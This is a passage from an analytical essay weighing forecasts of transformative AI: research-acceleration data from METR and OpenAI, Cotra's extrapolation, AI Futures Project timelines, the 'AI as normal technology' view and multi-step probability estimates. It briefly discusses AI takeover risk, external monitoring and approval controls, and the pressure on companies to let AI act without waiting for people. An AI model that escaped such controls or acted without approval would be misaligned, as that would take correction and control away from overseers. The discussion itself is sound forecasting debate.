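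Even a real doubling would not show that r is above 1. Good tools can give researchers a one-time speedup, after which progress continues at the new speed or slows as ideas run out. For r to be above 1, the loop has to keep getting faster, and one year of data is not much to judge that by.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that coding agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for less time than people worked. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

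People were still making the main decisions. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required humans to intervene at least once. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026), dated November 18, is subtitled "The jagged frontier". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference (running a finished model).

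Such unevenness limits how much the loop can speed up. If agents did four-fifths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only five times as fast. OpenAI similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks. Its figures show that the inputs to research are growing quickly, but they are much weaker evidence about r, which concerns what the research produces.

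### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more, perhaps ten times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

AI ability improves through better software and more computing power for training. Suppose each has contributed half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra's range is two to three times, which allows for some uncertainty about the acceleration and its cause.

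Software research in turn needs both labor and chips for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so tripling output takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range becomes four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Accounting for this brings her to about ten, which she compares to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Some Anthropic employees informally put the speedup from internal models at about 12.

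If better models keep adding to the speedup, the gains compound. Her naive extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year.

The weak point is the squaring, which magnifies any error in the starting number. Under the half-and-half split, if AI caused all of the acceleration, METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers requires researchers to be only about three times as fast. The lowest estimate, 1.1, requires them to be 1.4 times as fast, and the highest, 2.9, requires them to be 23 times as fast.

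Other estimates of the speedup are lower than ten. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) based an estimate on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If they used to spend half their time coding, each researcher would be about 2.8 times as productive under the same kind of model, or less if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. In a May survey by METR (2026), people typically estimated that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Neither result refutes Cotra, since both predate the models METR examined in the autumn. But if the speedup rose from about three to ten between July and November, that increase would be as striking as anything in the public assessment.

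### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a model that turns evidence like this into dates. The model tracks effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the software, and estimates how much AI needs to reach certain milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** is good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
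- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

As AI takes over more of the research, the model speeds up the growth of effective compute, which brings the later milestones closer.

The forecast date for the Automated Coder at first depended on METR's measure of task length. But nobody knew how long a task AI would have to manage before a company could do without its programmers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

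The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the level needed for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The authors combine results from the full model with their own judgment, so their final dates differ somewhat.

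| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The April change came mainly from faster growth in task length. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimates of its doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. The August changes were smaller.

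The METR assessment then moved all of them at once. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

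Others had also expected less. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discussed what it would mean if AI had the same effect as making Anthropic's staff work four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, thought this very unlikely and said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it.

Lifland and colleagues checked their new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027. Employees' estimates of their speedup gave mid-2028. The researchers also kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May.

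This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it. The full model had also just been wrong about a short-term forecast. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November, and the authors have not worked out why it was wrong. Small changes in such models can move the date by years. A simplified version with eight parameters, described in one of METR's *Notes* from February, put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

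In August, Lifland also gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would not arrive until after October 2070, nearly the end of Newman's fifty years. He may have been too cautious, but his median for that milestone was still 2030 three months before he came to expect a harder one in 2027. Someone whose forecast moves that far on one assessment should be ready to move it back if the next one is disappointing.

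### A one-in-three chance within a year

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. Speaking for himself in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

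That is an extraordinary forecast from someone with his experience, though it leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence takes longer. If the loop failed to take off in one year, that would be evidence that something was holding it back, so the chance for the following year should be lower. Repeating the one-in-three chance every year, which would make superintelligence 98% likely within a decade, would therefore overstate the odds.

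### Those who think the reaction is too strong

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts much of this argument but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that under exponential growth, small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates. He also thinks many people are correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months.

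Ege Erdil disagrees more strongly. He debated Kokotajlo in late November on Patel's episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is still 35 years before Newman's deadline.

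Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, questioned what AI research would have to optimize. Developers can train AI to improve a score, but she argued that turning vague goals into scores that AI cannot game is "most of the game of making AGI". Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, replied that good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that better learning methods tend to carry over to new uses. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for writing and images.

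His reply makes a convincing case that useful scores exist, but a less convincing one that improving them brings every skill that matters. By Patel's own account, GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. METR's assessment has the same gap, because it concerns well-specified tasks, which Newman already expected AI to do well. If AI research is mostly well-specified work, as Patel thinks, the loop could speed up before AI is any good at messy office work, and that skill would then have to come out of the loop itself.

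### From automated research to a level 10

An automated AI researcher would not be a 10 under any of the definitions. To lead to one, it would have to produce AI that is better than people at nearly everything, and r would have to stay high enough for long enough for that to happen. That AI would already be a 10 under Mowshowitz's definition, and an AI takeover of the kind Christiano fears would be a 10 under Silver's. Newman's definition also requires capable robots and new materials, which forecasts about white-collar work don't cover.

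Firms and institutions would also have to adopt such AI before it changed society. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that better AI will remove fewer of the obstacles than people assume.

The time these steps take may not matter much to the claim that AI could reach a 10 within fifty years. If AI takes over research in 2027, or even in 2040, decades remain for everything else. But for fifty years to be *much* too long, the robots, mines and factories would have to follow within perhaps ten years. Thinking ten times faster would help people design a factory, but the concrete would take as long to set as before. Superintelligent AI might find ways of building that avoid most such delays, and the people who expect a 10 by the 2030s are relying on that.

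## The case that AI will spread at the pace of ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, because obstacles outside the laboratory will set the pace of change however fast AI itself improves. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean that AI is minor.

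### From a new model to a changed industry

According to the essay, AI methods, the applications that companies build from them, and the adoption and diffusion of those applications are separate stages that advance at different speeds. Narayanan used software as an example of these stages in a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*

| Stage | What happens in software | What slows it down |
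|---|---|---|
| Methods | Models get better at programming | Computers can't easily check whether a research idea is creative or important |
| Applications | Companies turn the models into coding agents | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to use the agents well | Learning takes practice |
| Adaptation | Perhaps companies write their own software instead of buying it | Organizations, industries and laws have to change |

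Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

Narayanan attributes much of the delay between models and products to unreliability. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks might always succeed at the same 70%, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, so it is useless without supervision. Both agents would get the same score on most tests. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately from accuracy for models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He says an agent can currently meet only two of three goals at once: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks and running without people.

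Tests can also measure the wrong thing. *Lab vs. Life*, Newman's analysis of the essay, quotes its example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam tests knowledge of the law more than the practical skills lawyers need, so the score is weak evidence that AI can practice law.

Where mistakes are dangerous, users have good reason to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes a system for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration into clinics. This delay is years rather than decades, so the longer delays that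 Narayanan and Kapoor predict would have to come from reorganizing hospitals around the new tools.

Institutional change can take much longer than any approval process. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also expect competition to cancel out some of the gains from AI. For example, AI makes lawsuits easier to file, which creates more work for opposing lawyers.

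### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. People today can do far more than people in the ancient past, mostly because of accumulated knowledge and better tools. AI is another such tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. Narayanan describes a race between AI acting alone and people using AI, and he thinks people can win it.

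He also thinks many tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Chaos makes it impossible to forecast the exact weather a year ahead, and a new drug may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials. The guide repeats the essay's prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections.

These examples show that intelligence can't do everything, but not how much it can do. Chess suggests that people working with AI may not stay ahead of AI alone. For some years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, until the programs improved so much that the person had little to add. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has surpassed people at chess, but think few real-world tasks resemble it. If many do, people will eventually be kept in charge of AI for reasons of law or principle, and no longer because they improve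 its work.

### What happened with electric motors

The main precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine, so machines had to stand where the belts could reach them.

Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left everything else in place, which gained them little. The large gains came after they gave machines their own motors. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, which made the assembly line practical. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers. Narayanan says it took 40 years to work all this out.

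*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara Falls power plant opened. They didn't supply half until about 1920.

Part of this delay should be much shorter for AI. A steam-powered factory still worked, so its owner had reason to wait until the equipment wore out. AI runs on computers that most offices already have, and as Anthropic (2025) points out in its Economic Index, people can start using it just by typing or speaking.

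As Sarma and colleagues suggest, AI can also help install itself, whereas a motor could not redesign a factory's floor plan. A good coding agent can connect a new system to an old database, and a good chatbot can write the training manual. But much of the work of reorganizing is getting people to agree. AI can draft a new licensing rule in seconds, but a legislature still has to pass it, and a manager may not want a plan that eliminates their department.

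New companies can avoid some of these arguments because they have no old departments to abolish. This should make change fast in software, where anyone can start a company, and slower in medicine or aviation, where newcomers need licenses.

The comparison with electricity gets weaker as AI becomes more like a worker. Narayanan notes that electricity failed as a drop-in replacement for steam, and he expects AI agents to fail as drop-in replacements for employees. But a company doesn't rebuild its office each time it hires somebody. If AI could learn a job as a new employee does, which is close to what Newman means by his first pillar, firms could use it before they worked out a better way to organize. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, goes further and says the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can do everything people can, only better. That leaves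 out the laws and customs that would apply even to a perfect artificial employee, but the comparison with electricity does depend most on the assumption that AI can't.

### Uptake to the end of 2026

AI use is spreading quickly, but most of it is still light.

| Measure in the United States | Figure |
|---|---|
| Firms with employees that use AI, October 2026 | 24% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year, third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
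| Employees who use AI at work every day, third quarter of 2026 | 16% |

The first figure comes from *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, which notes that about the same share of workers used computers seven years after the first PCs. It calls the spread of AI at work fast but not unprecedented. Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December also put the share of firms at about a quarter, and at more than 60% among computing and publishing firms. The two figures for employees come from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

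The effects on profits are harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. In May, the journalist Derek Thompson observed that economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan cited these observations in their newsletter as an area of agreement. However, some evidence suggests harm to people starting their careers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites an estimate that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers.

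The case for exceptional speed is based on how many people use AI and how much money is spent on it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and that AI had reached levels of use in two years that took the internet about five. Anthropic's annualized revenue went from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. Private investment in American AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025.

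Kapoor and Narayanan reply that access to AI is not the same as diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later, according to their guide. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. A survey finding that most doctors use AI included those who used it to transcribe their notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

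Reasoning models also provide some evidence against this view. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and according to the guide, this dramatically increased the use of reasoning models. One product update removed a barrier that had lasted most of a year, without anyone having to retrain the users.

Revenue is better evidence than user counts, since companies seldom keep paying for a tool that nobody uses. But a few heavy users can account for much of it, and Anthropic found that use was concentrated in a small number of places and tasks. So fast revenue growth shows strong demand, but not that whole industries have reorganized.

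The record so far fits the slow view well, but it is only weak evidence against the fast view. People who expect AI to take over AI research think the largest effects will begin inside a few laboratories, so they would also expect ordinary economic statistics in 2026.

### More code, but not much more software

Programmers took up AI early, and they leave detailed records of their work. If AI is going to transform any industry quickly, software should be the first.

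*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared companies that adopted AI early with companies that adopted it later or not at all, using records of about 300 million work events at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. After companies adopted coding agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. But the number of finished tasks and projects did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

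Code review was the bottleneck. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that review times rose 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment and can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in companies' total staff.

Ars Technica covered the study in October, and Slashdot shared its report under the headline "AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software". The headline is slightly too strong, because the results are compatible with an increase in finished work of up to 12%. The data also predate the stronger models that arrived from spring 2026 onward.

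*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) did find more finished software. It followed more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. For developers who used every generation of tools up to the latest agents, the gains shrank at each step toward a product.

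| What they counted | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common in most of the four large app stores they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The study couldn't measure software quality directly, and it left out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

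Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, is low, at 0.25. At that value, if code and human effort counted equally, unlimited code with no extra human effort would raise output by only about 26%.

Narayanan reaches a similar conclusion from how programmers spend their time. Programmers decide what to build, write the code, test it, deliver it and take responsibility for it. Writing and debugging were perhaps a third of the work. If AI made that third instant but didn't help with the rest, a programmer could finish one and a half times as much.

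People who hold this view disagree with those who expect AI to spread faster about whether AI will help with the rest. Code review consists mostly of reading, testing and judging software, none of which obviously requires a human. But someone who must answer for a bank's payment system may still want a human to check it, however good the AI reviewer is. The studies show that review is a bottleneck at companies today, but they can't show how long it will remain one.

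### How long "for a while" can last

Newman accepts that obstacles like these will slow AI down "for a while", but the delay could still fit within fifty years. If AI took 40 years to spread, as factory electrification did, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, it would finish in 2062, 13 years before the fifty-year period ends. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, argues that a slow change can still be different in kind from earlier ones.

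The essay is consistent with this. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI in the world they describe is far more advanced than today's, and they say "We do not know" about what comes after that world. Narayanan expects society to have fundamentally reorganized work in a couple of decades, which would leave about thirty years before Newman's deadline. The Effective Altruism Forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* objects that the future Narayanan foresees already sounds like AGI, because company bosses could hand most of their big decisions to AI.

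But the delays may run one after another. If robots as capable as people arrive only in the 2050s and then need 40 years to spread, they won't have remade the economy until the 2090s. Slow diffusion can make a forecast for 2075 wrong even if the change comes later. Slow diffusion matters most under Silver's definition, since inventing the robots may be enough to meet Newman's.

### Control as a choice

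Narayanan and Kapoor's second answer is that people should keep some of the obstacles. They say many limits on the power of AI "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. A company can restrict what an AI can access, monitor it and require a person's approval for important actions. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI in this way. Narayanan considers a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", even if the AI does exactly what its makers intended. He says avoiding that future will take policy and politics, and he doesn't think success is guaranteed.

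This part of the argument is both a recommendation and a forecast, and the forecast has to hold for a long time and in many places. While AI remains unreliable, companies benefit from being cautious. If it were reliable, a company that let it make decisions without waiting for people would gain an advantage, and rivals would feel pressure to do the same. The forecast will be tested when waiting for a person makes the results worse.

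Keeping people in control would prevent an AI takeover, but it wouldn't rule out a 10 as Newman or Mowshowitz defines it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject Mowshowitz's version because they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

Slow diffusion also doesn't protect against deliberate harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson largely accepts the essay's economics but worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They want societies to strengthen their defenses, and warn that extraordinary restrictions on AI companies would have serious drawbacks and be brittle. A disaster could therefore change the world quickly even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the economy.

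### Their reply on self-improving AI

The strongest challenge to the view that AI will spread slowly is that AI might improve itself. Narayanan said in July that he takes this possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. In his keynote he argued that none of recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence implies any of the others. At one extreme of self-improvement, a company might announce that its AI had built its own successor when the AI had only tested thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that worked. At the other, AI might replace the creativity of the whole research community. He expects near-term self-improvement to help mainly with qualities computers can check, such as speed and efficiency.

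METR's assessment of Anthropic, published four months later, makes the first step of the opposing argument more plausible, but it doesn't refute him because it concerns well-specified tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

### Its place on the scale and what would refute it

This view puts AI at about an 8 or a 9 on Silver's scale. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which is an 8, but Narayanan also calls AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which suggests a 9.

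Proponents of this view write that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of it, just as disappointment with GPT-5 shouldn't have made anyone more sympathetic. They say their thesis seems almost tautological to people who share it, and they decline to say what 2035 or 2045 will look like. This makes the general framework hard to test, but the prediction that adaptation takes decades is specific enough to be proved wrong.

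Software offers the earliest test. If companies let AI handle review and delivery as well as coding, and within a few years the output of finished software grows as fast as the output of code, Narayanan will have been wrong about where the bottleneck lies. Stronger evidence would have to come from a heavily regulated industry with old institutions. If hospitals or insurers reorganized around AI and doubled their output per worker in five years without losing quality, that growth of about 15% a year would be very hard to reconcile with the view that AI will take decades to spread.

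## The case that a level 10 is improbable even in fifty years

Most people who expect AI to spread slowly still think it will transform the world eventually. More skeptical people doubt that AI will reach a 10 within fifty years, and some estimate the probability, either by multiplying the chances of each necessary step or by looking at how often changes this large have happened before. Both methods can produce a figure of about 0.4%, but the match is a coincidence, and neither figure is very reliable as an estimate for 2075.

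### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The best-known attempt to multiply the chances of the steps required is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Their target was AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. This target is close to the first two of Newman's pillars, though he sets no limit on cost. They split the path into ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming all the earlier steps succeed.

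| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
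| Delays that AI itself causes don't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest estimate, 16% for cheap running costs, depends on how much computing the human brain does. Sanders explained the reasoning in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *transformative agi by 2043 is less than 1 likely*. He and Allyn-Feuer assumed that matching one synapse, a connection between brain cells, takes about a million operations a second. Matching a whole brain would then take at least 10^20 operations a second, the full output of roughly 100,000 of the best AI chips of 2023. Nobody could rent that much computing for $25 an hour, so software and hardware would have to become vastly more efficient. Because the true requirement is so uncertain, Sanders and Allyn-Feuer averaged the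 chances of success across a wide range of possible values.

Sanders argued that today's robots couldn't do most human jobs even with a human mind in charge. Plenty of people would operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet companies rarely hire them to. The 46% estimate for chips and power is conditional on the first four steps succeeding. He wrote that it would be much lower without that condition.

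The last five estimates are easy to misread. The 70% for war, for example, is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace. The estimate for depressions is based on an assumed risk of 0.5% a year, or about 10% over twenty years, and a guess that around half of these depressions would delay AGI past 2043.

### Moving the deadline to 2075

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also estimated a 41% chance of AGI by 2100. A straight line between their estimates for 2043 and 2100 gives about 23% for 2075, and a constant yearly chance after 2043 gives about 26%. So the best-known argument that AGI is very unlikely within twenty years implies about a one-in-four chance over the fifty years that Newman allows.

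The change is so large because small improvements multiply too. Ten steps have a joint chance of 0.4% if the average step has a 58% chance, and 41% if the average step has a 91% chance.

Several steps become much easier with more time. Sanders defended the 40% for fast learning partly by pointing out that AGI invented in 2038 would have only four years to learn nearly every human job. Some of that learning requires slow feedback from the real world, and companies rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever. With a 2075 deadline, the same AGI would have 37 years. A war that delayed progress by a decade would also matter much less to a forecast for 2075, unless AGI would otherwise have arrived just before the deadline.

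A war or a worldwide ban is more likely in fifty years than in twenty, and a ban could last. New materials, Newman's third pillar, would also add an eleventh step. If that step had an 80% chance, the overall chance would fall from one in four to one in five.

### Updating the estimates

The 2023 estimates also need revising, especially for the steps on algorithms and running costs, because AI has improved a great deal since. Commercial models now complete software tasks that take experts hours, using far less than 10^20 operations a second. It is less clear whether the estimate for learning needs revising, since models still keep little of what they learn on the job.

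| Change to the 2023 estimates | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Running costs raised from 16% to 36% | 0.9% |
| Algorithms at 80%, learning and running costs at 50% each | 2% |
| Algorithms, learning and running costs all certain | 10% |
| Robots, chips and power certain as well | 38% |

Sanders conceded in the thread that he could be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat. He said that cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the running-cost step. The second row of the table adds 20 points, and the total stays below 1%. Setting the first three steps to 100% raises the total only to 10%, because seven other estimates still apply. Anyone who thinks AGI is likely by 2043 therefore has to reject the pessimism about computing and also think either that the later estimates are much too low or that multiplying them is the wrong method.

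The new evidence affects the later steps too. Sanders and his main critic in the thread, whom he addresses as Paul, agreed that they differed most on how fast AI would improve itself. Sanders reasoned that if AI did half the work of a laboratory with 400 employees, the laboratory could do the work of 800, which he thought was good but not "path-breaking". He also argued that shortages of money and chips limit progress more than a shortage of smart people, since millions of them could already be doing AI research if anyone would pay them. The speedup that METR found at Anthropic is evidence for Paul's side, though it may not last. If it does, AGI would arrive earlier, and wars and depressions would have less time to interrupt its development.

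### The objection to multiplying steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this way of estimating the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event, even one that actually happened, looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough stages and gives each a cautious probability. Ten stages at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, and twenty at 90% give 12%.

Silver once made this mistake. In August 2015 he divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove a forecast was bad, but the stages were clearly related. A candidate who survives the first three is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances in the next three should be better than even.

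Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's error and say their method avoids it, because each of their estimates assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. This reasoning is mathematically sound, since the chance that A and B both happen equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A, however closely the two are related. But if the ten figures ignored these relationships, the true joint chance could be anywhere up to 16%, the smallest of the ten.

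People find it hard to estimate the later steps as if the earlier ones had already succeeded. One commenter noticed that the risk of a depression looked like an ordinary historical average. A severe depression ought to be less likely than usual in a world where AI already did a fifth of today's work and was improving quickly. Sanders replied that AGI couldn't help build the chips needed for its own training, so only its weaker predecessors could speed up the earlier steps. That is true, but in 2026 those predecessors are already writing much of the code.

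The steps are also linked because the chance of each depends on how hard AGI is to build, which is uncertain. Suppose there is a 15% chance that AGI is fairly easy to build, so that each of the five technical steps has a 90% chance of success. Even with the published odds on regulation, war and the other dangers, that possibility alone adds 3.3 percentage points to the total probability, eight times the published estimate.

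Paul had a different objection, which applies even when the conditional probabilities are estimated carefully. He compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random numbers will be above average, and then requiring all five to be above average. The sum has an even chance of being above average, but the chance that all five numbers are is only 1 in 32. Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, and more capable AI can make do with clumsier robots, so the combination can be good enough even if one part misses its target.

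Sanders answered that the chip estimates already allow for a range of computing needs, and that war counts as a failure only if it delays AGI past the deadline. Defined that way, each step is necessary. But the list still accounts for bad surprises more fully than good ones. It has a separate entry for war delaying AGI, but none for war making governments rush to build it. Another commenter estimated a roughly 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make AGI by 2043 more likely.

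Sanders also disputed that 0.4% is an overconfident answer. His estimates for the individual steps run from 16% to 95%, and he said their product is small because he is uncertain about so many things. In his view, people who are nearly sure of every step are the overconfident ones. That argument would be persuasive if the steps were independent. But if most of them depend on one unknown, such as how much computing intelligence requires, he has counted the same uncertainty several times.

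Dividing a problem into steps can still work well. A commenter pointed out that online businesses predict sales better by estimating how many visitors will reach each stage of a purchase than by guessing the final number. But those businesses have records of thousands of visitors at each stage, while no AGI project on record has reached the end. Mowshowitz complains that people arguing AI will turn out fine have a related habit of showing that one particular disaster has many steps and then concluding that no disaster will happen.

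The list of steps is more useful than the combined probability. It shows why even brilliant AI could still not be doing most physical work in 2043, and it lets people who disagree point to the estimate they would change. The combined probability is of very little use for 2075, because ten steps at 90% each give 35%, ten at 95% give 60%, and nobody can forecast the 2070s well enough to tell 90% from 95%.

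### Three base rates

A base-rate estimate starts from how often events of a given kind have happened. This avoids arguments about individual steps, but the estimate depends heavily on which events one counts.

Silver's rule is that each level is ten times rarer than the one below. By that rule, there has been at most about one level 10 so far, which he places in roughly the past 12,000 years. One event in 12,000 years means a yearly chance of 1 in 12,000, or about 0.4% over fifty years.

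Other readings of the same scale give very different results. Two of Silver's 9s, the printing press and nuclear weapons, came within the past 600 years. At that rate of one every 300 years, the rarity rule would imply a 10 every 3,000 years, or a 1.7% chance in fifty years. If the only precedent for a 10 is the appearance of *Homo sapiens* some 300,000 years ago, the chance is below 0.02%.

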